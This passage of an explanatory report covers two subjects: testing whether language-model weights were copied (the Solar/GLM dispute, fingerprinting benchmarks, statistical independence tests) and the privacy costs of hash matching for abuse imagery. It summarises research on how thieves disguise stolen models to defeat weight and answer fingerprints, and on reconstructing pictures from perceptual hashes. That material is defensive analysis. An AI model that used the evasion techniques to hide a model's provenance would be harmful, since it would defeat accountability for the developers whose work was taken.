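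Ko apologised on 3 January for publishing the claim "without more rigorously verifying the basis", according to DigitalToday. The science ministry had also planned an extra round of verification for Upstage's model, KoreaTechDesk reports.

Ko's company, Sionic AI, withdrew its earlier conclusion in a new analysis, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. The analysis compared Solar and GLM with INTELLECT-3, which its developer fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and with Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft developed independently. The last column gives the similarity after subtracting each model's average from its weights.

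| Models compared | Known relationship | Cosine similarity | After subtracting the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Parent and derivative | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Solar and Phi | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM and Phi | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By the original measure, GLM was more similar to Phi than to Solar.

### How unrelated weights can look 98% similar

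Cosine similarity is misleading when all the numbers in both lists lie near the same positive value. Suppose two models have independent lists of normalisation weights, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Because the lists are independent, the average product of matching entries is simply the product of the two averages:

```
average product of matching entries:  1 × 1 = 1
average square of an entry:           1² + 0.15² = 1.0225

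cosine similarity:                    1 / 1.0225 ≈ 0.978
```

The two lists share only their average, yet they score about 0.98. Longer lists don't help, because they only bring the score closer to 0.978.

Solar's normalisation weights average 0.3 to 0.4 rather than 1, but cosine similarity ignores overall scale, so only the spread relative to the average matters. If both models had a spread of about 23% of their average, unrelated weights would score 0.95, the same as Solar and GLM.

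Subtracting each list's average solves this problem. Unrelated lists then typically score within about 0.016 of zero when they have 4,096 entries, as they do in these models. Solar and GLM scored 0.01, while the true derivative still scored 1.00.

Normalisation weights behave this way because developers usually start them all at 1 and training tends to keep them positive. The large attention matrices contain both positive and negative weights, so unrelated models score near zero without any correction. The correlation between HonestAGI's curves already subtracts the averages, but it can still be high for unrelated models if their curves follow a similar trend from the first layer to the last.

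A fair comparison needs a baseline, obtained by applying the same measure to the same parameters in other models. Some should be unrelated models of similar size and design, ideally with similar training recipes, and others should be known derivatives. Sionic AI compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM. If Solar had inherited GLM's weights, matching layers should have been noticeably more similar than non-matching ones, but average similarity was 0.950 for matching layers and 0.940 for non-matching layers.

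Known derivatives also need checking. INTELLECT-3's perfect score would mean little if its developer had left the normalisation weights unchanged. Sionic AI found that fine-tuning had changed more than 90% of those weights in the first three layers, but only slightly.

The new analysis covered about 190,000 of Solar's 100 billion weights, so Sionic AI did not treat it as proof that Solar was independent. Sionic AI recommended further tests with HuRef and REEF. Upstage's logs and checkpoints are better evidence of Solar's independence or lack of it, because early checkpoints can show whether training began with random weights or someone else's.

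### Independent tests of the methods

Shao and colleagues tested HonestAGI's method and seven others on a collection called LeaFBench. They compared 13 source models with 149 models, which gave 1,937 pairs. The table shows the detection rate when each method's threshold allows a 1% false match rate.

| Method | What it compares | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| HonestAGI's | Spread of the weights in each layer | 99.2% |
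| HuRef | Products of weight matrices | 94.3% |
| REEF | Internal activity | 63.4% |
| Gradient | How training signals would change the weights | 37.4% |
| Four methods without access to the weights | Answers to prompts | 22.7% to 35.6% |

HonestAGI's method ranked first in the test, which makes its claim about Pangu somewhat more credible. But the six kinds of weight change in the collection did not include upcycling, the change the method supposedly detected in Pangu, so the test doesn't show how well the method detects upcycling.

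The collection is also less varied than its count of 149 models suggests. Many are the same weights run with different instructions or settings, which makes no difference to a method that reads the weights. Zhang and colleagues used the collection for the SELF test described earlier and counted only 65 models, all from seven base models. Because derivatives of one base tend to have similar fingerprints, the collection provides closer to 21 independent pairs (7 × 6 / 2) than 1,937 for testing false matches.

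For 12 of the 13 source models, HuRef and HonestAGI's method both ranked every derivative above every unrelated model. The exception was TinyLlama, possibly because of the lightly merged TinyLlama derivative that SELF missed, which HuRef and REEF also missed.

Both methods also scored perfectly on models that Shao and colleagues classed as distilled. But they count a model as a derivative only if it inherits many of its parent's weights, so these distilled models probably started as copies of the base model, as DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model did.

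### What 100 correct results can prove

Suppose a method makes no false matches among *n* independent pairs of unrelated models. If its true false match rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest rate that the test cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05    →    p ≈ 3 / n

n = 100:    p ≈ 3%
n = 107:    p ≈ 2.8%
```

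The second figure applies to modelDNA's test on 107 unrelated pairs. Bin Adil and Aamir describe the result as "no errors at this scale".

At a false match rate of 2.8%, comparing one leaked model with all 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face would produce about 81,000 false matches. The expected number would fall below one only if the rate were below one in 2.9 million, and confirming such a rate would take about 8.7 million independent pairs tested without an error. modelDNA's reference database contains 37 base models, which make only 666 pairs, and those aren't fully independent because each model appears in 36 of them.

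The actual rate could be far below the limit, and many of the 2.9 million models have a different size or design that would rule them out. False matches would also cluster, because a leaked model that happened to resemble a popular base model would probably match most of the base model's derivatives too.

A 3% error rate matters less when there is already a reason to suspect a particular model, such as a former employee's statement. But if someone compares a model with thousands of others and publishes only the highest score, the match may well be false.

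### Testing whether two models are independent

Statistical tests such as those in *Independence Tests for Language Models* don't need a large collection of unrelated model pairs. One kind relies on the arbitrary order of a network's units. If two models are independent, the order of units in one should be unrelated to the order in the other. A program can shuffle one model's units many times and count how often a shuffled version scores at least as high as the original. If none of 999 shuffled versions does, the probability of such a high score by chance is at most one in 1,000.

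Shuffling would have exposed the problem with Ko's evidence. The cosine similarity between Solar and GLM came almost entirely from their averages, which shuffling doesn't change, so the shuffled versions would have scored about 0.95 too.

Shao and colleagues describe another method, MDIR, which looks for the exact transformation linking two models' weight matrices and uses a formula to calculate the probability of a chance match. A formula can give much smaller probabilities than a few thousand shuffles can, which is useful for a site with millions of models if the formula's assumptions hold.

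Even a tiny probability rules out only coincidence. It doesn't show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third.

### When someone disguises a model

A thief may alter a stolen model specifically to defeat a fingerprint, but most published robustness tests cover ordinary changes such as fine-tuning. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap. According to Shao and colleagues, the study found that attacks tailored to fingerprints based on a model's answers could get past existing checks with little loss of the model's usefulness.

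Russinovich and colleagues tested an earlier kind of planted fingerprint. It worked every time under default conditions, but less than 10% of the time when the model received different instructions about its writing style. An alternative version worked about 90% of the time with such instructions, but the model then followed ordinary instructions less reliably.

Shao and colleagues also tried two simple disguises on four methods that use only a model's answers. The disguises barely affected the scores, but those methods were already too weak for practical use.

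Disguising the weights, for example by rearranging a model's units, is just as effective against the simplest comparisons. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that such deliberate changes defeat three of modelDNA's four types of evidence, leaving only the singular values. They treat closely matching singular values combined with low direct similarity as suspicious in itself, but they don't claim that modelDNA would catch someone who had the resources to retrain the model on a large scale.

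Shao and colleagues found little research on erasing a fingerprint from a model's weights while keeping the model useful, and they judged that no existing attack was both fast and highly effective. The high detection rates above are therefore a poor guide to how weight fingerprints would perform against a skilled thief. A failed match is also weak evidence that a suspect is innocent if they had the means and motive to disguise a model.

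An accuser could also cheat by examining a rival's model and then choosing test prompts that it happens to answer in the required way. The cryptographic binding in Russinovich and colleagues' method makes this harder.

### What a match can justify

A single high score justifies a closer look if there is a suitable baseline to compare it with. Bin Adil and Aamir describe such a result as "weights are statistically consistent with derivation from X", and modelDNA shows the scores of unrelated models alongside the result. HonestAGI and Ko could both have started with a similarly modest claim.

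A well-supported match also justifies asking the other developer about licences and training records. A developer that trained its model from scratch should have early checkpoints and logs, and Upstage needed only a day to present its own. Training records may contain trade secrets, so refusing to show them doesn't prove copying.

A hosting site should require more than a claimed match before it removes a model. At a minimum, someone other than the accuser should have repeated the result, preferably with a different method, and the accuser should show that the uploader had no right to use the weights. In a legal claim, the accuser would also have to establish who owned what and which licence or law the defendant broke.

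Shared ancestry alone doesn't show theft, because developers often release weights for others to build on. According to the model card *GLM 4.5 Air GLM 4.6 Distill*, Zhipu released GLM-4.5-Air under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and further development. If Ko had been right, Upstage would have broken the rules of a government project but would not have stolen a model. The European Open Source AI Index's *Solar* lists Mistral 7B as the base of an earlier Upstage model, SOLAR-10.7B.

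Similarly, Alibaba had already made Qwen2.5-14B public, so the accusation against Huawei was mainly that it had misrepresented Pangu's origin and failed to credit Alibaba. Uncredited copying does happen. In June 2024, people who examined Llama3-V, a model by Stanford students, showed that it was largely a copy of the openly available MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

A match is stronger evidence of a leak if the developer never released the original weights, because nobody could have obtained them under an open licence. Investigators would still have to check that the two models weren't both derived from the same public model. They would also have to find out who took the weights, since the person now using them may have downloaded them under a different model name without knowing they had leaked.

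## What does hash matching cost in privacy, and who controls the list?

To find one listed file, a service has to check many files belonging to people who have done nothing wrong. A hash may reveal something about the picture or text it was made from, and a company or government can use scanning to learn what people keep and send. A false match can lead to someone losing an account or facing a police investigation. Because hardly anyone can see the items behind the hashes on a list, its keeper could add entries unrelated to the list's stated purpose.

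### What a perceptual hash gives away

NCMEC's Take It Down service computes hashes on the user's device, so the pictures never leave it. The service assured users that nobody could recreate a picture from its hash. Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) tested that assurance in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* by training an image generator to reconstruct photographs of celebrities' faces from their hashes. They tried PDQ, which Take It Down uses, as well as PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and a simple brightness hash. Using old, inexpensive hardware, they produced faces that often had the right hair colour, hair length and face shape, and sometimes part of the background.

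They concluded that services should guard perceptual hashes almost as carefully as the pictures. Their measurements support a weaker claim, at least for PDQ. On average, the PDQ code of a reconstructed face agreed with the original's code in 54.8% of its bits, and unrelated pictures agree in about 50%. The best reconstruction agreed in 69.5%:

```
bits that differ:  (1 − 0.695) × 256 ≈ 78
```

A service that allows up to 31 differing bits would not have matched even that reconstruction to its original. Hawkes and colleagues treat 50% agreement as recovering half of a picture's features, but two random codes also agree on about half their bits. A generator trained on faces will draw a convincing face from any code, so some of the detail may come from its training photographs rather than the code. Reconstructions from PhotoDNA's longer codes were closer to the originals.

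Kazempourradi and colleagues used a more informative test. They measured how often a thumbnail rebuilt from a code could be matched to the original among 5,000 product photographs. Random guessing would succeed 0.02% of the time.

| Code | Right original picked out |
|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 1.9% |
| DINOv2 (smaller version) | 1.7% |
| SSCD | 0.9% |
| PDQ | 0.2% |

All four codes leak information about the original picture. PDQ leaks the least, and even the code that leaks the most failed to identify the original 98 times out of 100. Thumbnails made from the learned descriptors still showed the colours, the layout and the kind of object, which could be embarrassing if the picture was intimate, though neither study tested intimate pictures.

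A blackmailer who obtained the list of reported hashes could check whether their victim had reported a picture. They would already have the picture, so they wouldn't need to reconstruct it from its hash.

Hawkes and colleagues advise people to report a picture only if it is already online or they have serious reason to expect someone to upload it. A person facing blackmail has such a reason, and the threatened upload is surely the greater danger for them. The advice makes more sense for someone with only a general worry about old pictures. The researchers wrote to NCMEC twice in 2023 about the claim on its website and had received no reply by publication.

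A secret key can reduce the leak. Kazempourradi and colleagues used a key to scramble DINOv2's descriptors before storing them. An attacker without the key then did no better than chance at picking out the original, while one who had the key still succeeded 0.8% of the time. Every company that computes matching codes needs the key, so a key protects a single company's database better than a list shared among dozens.

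### Guessing what is behind a digest

A SHA-256 digest can't be reversed, but anyone who guesses the original text can confirm the guess by hashing it. Suppose a company stores the digest of "[Name] has asked for a divorce", and an attacker knows everything but the name. Trying every name on a list of a million would take an ordinary computer about a second at most. A digest therefore protects a long, original prompt well but a short or predictable one poorly.

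A large model with eight billion weights at 16 bits each has 128 billion bits. Nobody could guess them all without having the file, so the file's digest tells an outsider almost nothing. But someone who already has the file can use the digest to learn that another person has an identical copy.

### Apple's plan of 2021

A company that stores readable copies of its users' pictures can already look at them, so hash matching adds little to what it could learn. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the service has to match files on the user's device before encrypting them, which is called client-side scanning.

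Apple announced its version in August 2021, for photographs being uploaded to iCloud. The phone would have computed each photograph's NeuralHash, and a cryptographic method called private set intersection would have compared it with the list. This method finds the items two parties have in common while hiding the rest. If a phone holds hashes 12, 47 and 85, and the list contains 31, 47 and 90, the company can learn that the phone holds 47 but nothing about 12 or 85. A further step would have hidden even the matches until an account had about 30.

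The main arrangements differ in what each side learns:

| Arrangement | What the service learns about the files | What the user can learn about the list |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning on the service's own computers | Everything, since it has readable copies | Nothing directly |
| Checking on the phone against a list stored there | Only what the phone reports | Possibly every hash, by taking the software apart |
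| Apple's plan | Nothing about any picture until the account passes the limit, then small versions of the matching ones | Nothing, not even whether a picture matched |

Apple's plan was a serious attempt to protect users' files, but privacy groups objected mainly to the list. They feared that Apple or NCMEC might add other entries if a government pressured them or an intruder got in, as Hawkes and colleagues explain. Apple postponed the plan within a month and dropped it in December 2022, the same month it announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos. In August 2023 it said it could not have built the system "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users".

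### The argument over checking before encryption

Child-protection organisations argue that the child in the picture also has a right to privacy, which each new copy violates again. In *Preventing the upload of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in E2EE environments* (2025), the charity IWF proposes a check that only blocks. The phone compares a picture's hash with the list and refuses to send the picture if there is a match. Otherwise, it encrypts and sends the picture as usual. The company sees neither the picture nor the message.

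The IWF points out that encrypted services already inspect some content before sending it. WhatsApp, for example, fetches a preview of a web link on the sender's phone, and some services check files for malware. The charity also reports that after Meta introduced end-to-end encryption on Messenger in December 2023, the company's reports of abuse material fell by 6.9 million, or about 40%, in a year. Part of the fall may be due to a change in how companies could group related reports, but there is no sign that abuse itself fell nearly as much. The UK government's *End-to-end encryption and child safety* similarly supports encryption but warns that, without safety features, it will prevent companies from seeing abuse images that people share repeatedly.

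Security researchers reply that a phone which checks messages on behalf of someone other than its owner no longer offers the privacy that encryption promises. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a group of them argued in 2021 that client-side scanning is in practice bulk interception, spread across every device. Once the software is on every phone, a government can search for something else just by changing the list. The campaigner Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning ahead of an EU meeting on 2 December 2026.

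The comparison between scanning for abuse images and scanning for malware is only partly convincing. A malware check protects the phone's owner, who would usually want it, whereas an abuse-image check acts against the sender's wishes. Independent researchers can also obtain the malware and confirm that it belongs on the list, but almost nobody may lawfully look at the original abuse images.

The IWF's design avoids one of the worst consequences of Apple's, because a false match would stop a picture from being sent but would not lead to a report. However, offenders would learn immediately which pictures are on the list, so they could keep altering a picture until it passed. Reporting matches would deter them more but make each false match much more harmful.

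Britain's Online Safety Act contains a power to require scanning of encrypted messages, but the government conceded that this was not yet technically feasible and said it would not use the power for now. The IWF argues that its proposal is feasible.

### What EU law allows

EU law protects the confidentiality of private messages, so messaging and webmail services needed an exemption to scan them. That exemption expired on 3 April 2026. A week earlier, the director of Europol, the EU's police agency, had expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. Member states approved a replacement on 23 July, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026). The replacement runs until 3 April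 2028.

The new exemption permits scanning but does not require it. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) excludes messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" rule out checking a picture on the phone just before encrypting it. The regulation also requires companies to use the least intrusive technology available, tell users about the scanning, handle complaints, and publish each technology's error rates every year. Its description of a hash as "non-reconvertible" is too strong for perceptual hashes.

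Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo currently scan voluntarily, according to Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*.

Negotiators are still working on permanent rules. The European Commission's proposal of May 2022 included mandatory scanning of encrypted messages on users' devices. Both the Parliament and, after years of talks, the member states rejected that part, as Rudl (2026) recounts in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*. The main dispute now concerns whom companies may scan:

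- The member states and the Commission want to make voluntary scanning of all users permanent. At least nine governments would include new abuse images and attempts to groom children, neither of which a hash list can detect.
- The Parliament wants compulsory searches aimed at particular suspects, with a judge's approval and only for known material.

The best argument for scanning everyone is that a match is often the first sign that someone is an offender, so companies that may search only suspects' accounts will miss people nobody suspects yet. The Parliament's side replies that mass scanning without suspicion is unlawful. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, told Rudl that any text allowing it would fail in court. The temporary regulation acknowledges that voluntary scanning interferes with the privacy of all users, and the Parliament's version would limit that interference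 to people a judge has reason to think are involved.

In June, the negotiators provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages. But a document leaked on 1 December showed that Ireland, which currently chairs the member states' meetings, had proposed that the rules on voluntary scanning no longer explicitly protect them. The German Bar Association warned that this could lead to client-side scanning, Reuter reports. The final round of talks is due on 8 December, and an agreement is far from certain. If the talks fail, the temporary rules continue to apply.

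### When the wrong person is flagged

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied them to Google's servers. Two days later Google closed his account, and he lost his email, his photographs and his phone number. Google also reported him, and the police searched his data before concluding that he had committed no crime. Google still refused to restore the account. The New York Times reported his case in August 2022, along with one in Houston, where the police also cleared a father who had taken pictures for a doctor.

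A classifier flagged both men. Their photographs were new, so no hash list could have contained them. Hash matching has an advantage here, because a new family photograph can match a listed picture only by accident. But an accidental match could have the same consequences, and the accuracy claims for PhotoDNA and NeuralHash are too uncertain to rule one out.

Human review did not clear the San Francisco father. Google said its reviewers had not seen a rash or redness in his pictures. Checking a hash match is easier because the reviewer can compare the two pictures instead of guessing why someone took one of them.

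The EU's temporary regulation nevertheless lets companies report hash matches to known material without human confirmation, which it requires only for previously unidentified material. Omitting this check is reasonable only if the match threshold is much stricter than the one Amazon used on its training data. The regulation does give users whose accounts are blocked the right to complain to the company and go to court, which would have helped the two fathers.

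### Who decides what goes on the list

A company that receives a hash list has to trust whoever maintains it. The company can't tell from a digest what the original file was. Even a rough face or outline reconstructed from a perceptual hash would not show whether the original was illegal. A government could therefore have a protest poster or a leaked document added to a list of abuse images, and the software would find people who had it.

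Sexton, the IWF's Chief Technology Officer, takes a different view in *Separating fact from fiction*, which says that tools for detecting abuse material cannot facilitate mass surveillance. This is true of a list that contains only abuse images, but the software compares whatever hashes it receives. Hash matching has already spread from abuse images to terrorist propaganda and intimate pictures. Those extensions were public and had good reasons, but the technology would not have prevented a secret or less defensible one.

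List keepers have internal safeguards. At least two people at the IWF review each picture or video, and it must be criminal under British law to go on the list. The charity's own staff carry out its quality checks, which it calls an independent audit. Some of the material comes from a British government database, but IWF staff assess it themselves. These safeguards protect well against mistakes, but less well against a government that can put pressure on the organisation.

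Apple proposed stronger safeguards in its 2021 security assessment. It would have accepted a hash only if child-protection organisations in at least two countries had supplied it independently, so no single government could have added an entry through its own organisation. Apple also planned to publish a digest of the encrypted list so users could confirm that their phones had the same list as everyone else's. If a protest poster had matched the list, Apple's reviewers would have seen what it was. The IWF's design has no reviewers, but the sender would at least notice that the phone had blocked a harmless picture.

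Cryptography can replace some of this trust. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, a 2023 paper by Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer cited by Hawkes and colleagues, describes methods that let a list keeper prove that named organisations approved every entry, or that a particular lawful picture is not on the list, without revealing the list. The methods can also ensure that users eventually learn about false matches. However, a proof of approval can't show that the approved pictures are illegal, and outsiders can ask only about pictures they already suspect are listed. Someone still has to inspect the originals, which could be an outside auditor with the legal right to see a random sample.

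Even if the list contains only what it should, a neural hash could still be misused. Hawkes and colleagues cite research showing that someone could train a hash function to recognise both copies of listed pictures and a chosen person's face. An auditor would therefore have to examine the network as well as the list.

Private matching protects users' files, but it makes the list harder to inspect. Hawkes and colleagues want Take It Down to use private set intersection so that platforms learn only the hashes of reported pictures they already hold. Hashes of pictures that never appear online would stay secret, which would remove most of the danger of someone reconstructing the pictures from their hashes. But a large platform holds billions of pictures, and the researchers knew of no existing method that could work at that scale. Matching altered copies is harder still, since basic private set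 intersection finds only identical hashes.

### Prompts, outputs and private models

An AI company has to keep its model's answers, or embeddings that preserve much of their meaning, to recognise reworded copies. SHA-256 digests would expose less about users but match only exact copies, and anyone who obtained the digests could still recover short answers by guessing. A company could limit the loss of privacy by keeping only the answers that a reviewer has judged dangerous and deleting the rest on its normal schedule.

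Generated pictures raise a similar problem. The C2PA standard for signed records of origin lets a picture's record include a perceptual hash or learned descriptor, which anyone reading the record can see. Kazempourradi and colleagues warn that such a code can reveal part of the picture. If a company published these codes for every picture its users generated, it would in effect publish rough thumbnails of the private ones too.

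Checking private model repositories for exact copies of leaked checkpoints would intrude much less. A hosting site could compare the digests it already stores against a list of digests of leaked files, without anyone opening a repository, and would learn only which accounts hold a listed file. Weight fingerprints would reveal more, because they could show which public model a company had secretly used to build an unreleased product. A false match could also lock a company out of its own work, so the site should ask for an explanation before it acts.

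A list of leaked checkpoints also needs less secrecy than a list of abuse images. Nobody can reconstruct a model from its digest, so the keeper could publish the whole list, and anyone could check whether it included a model that its developer had lawfully released. Thieves could learn from the list which files to alter, but they can easily alter every file without it.
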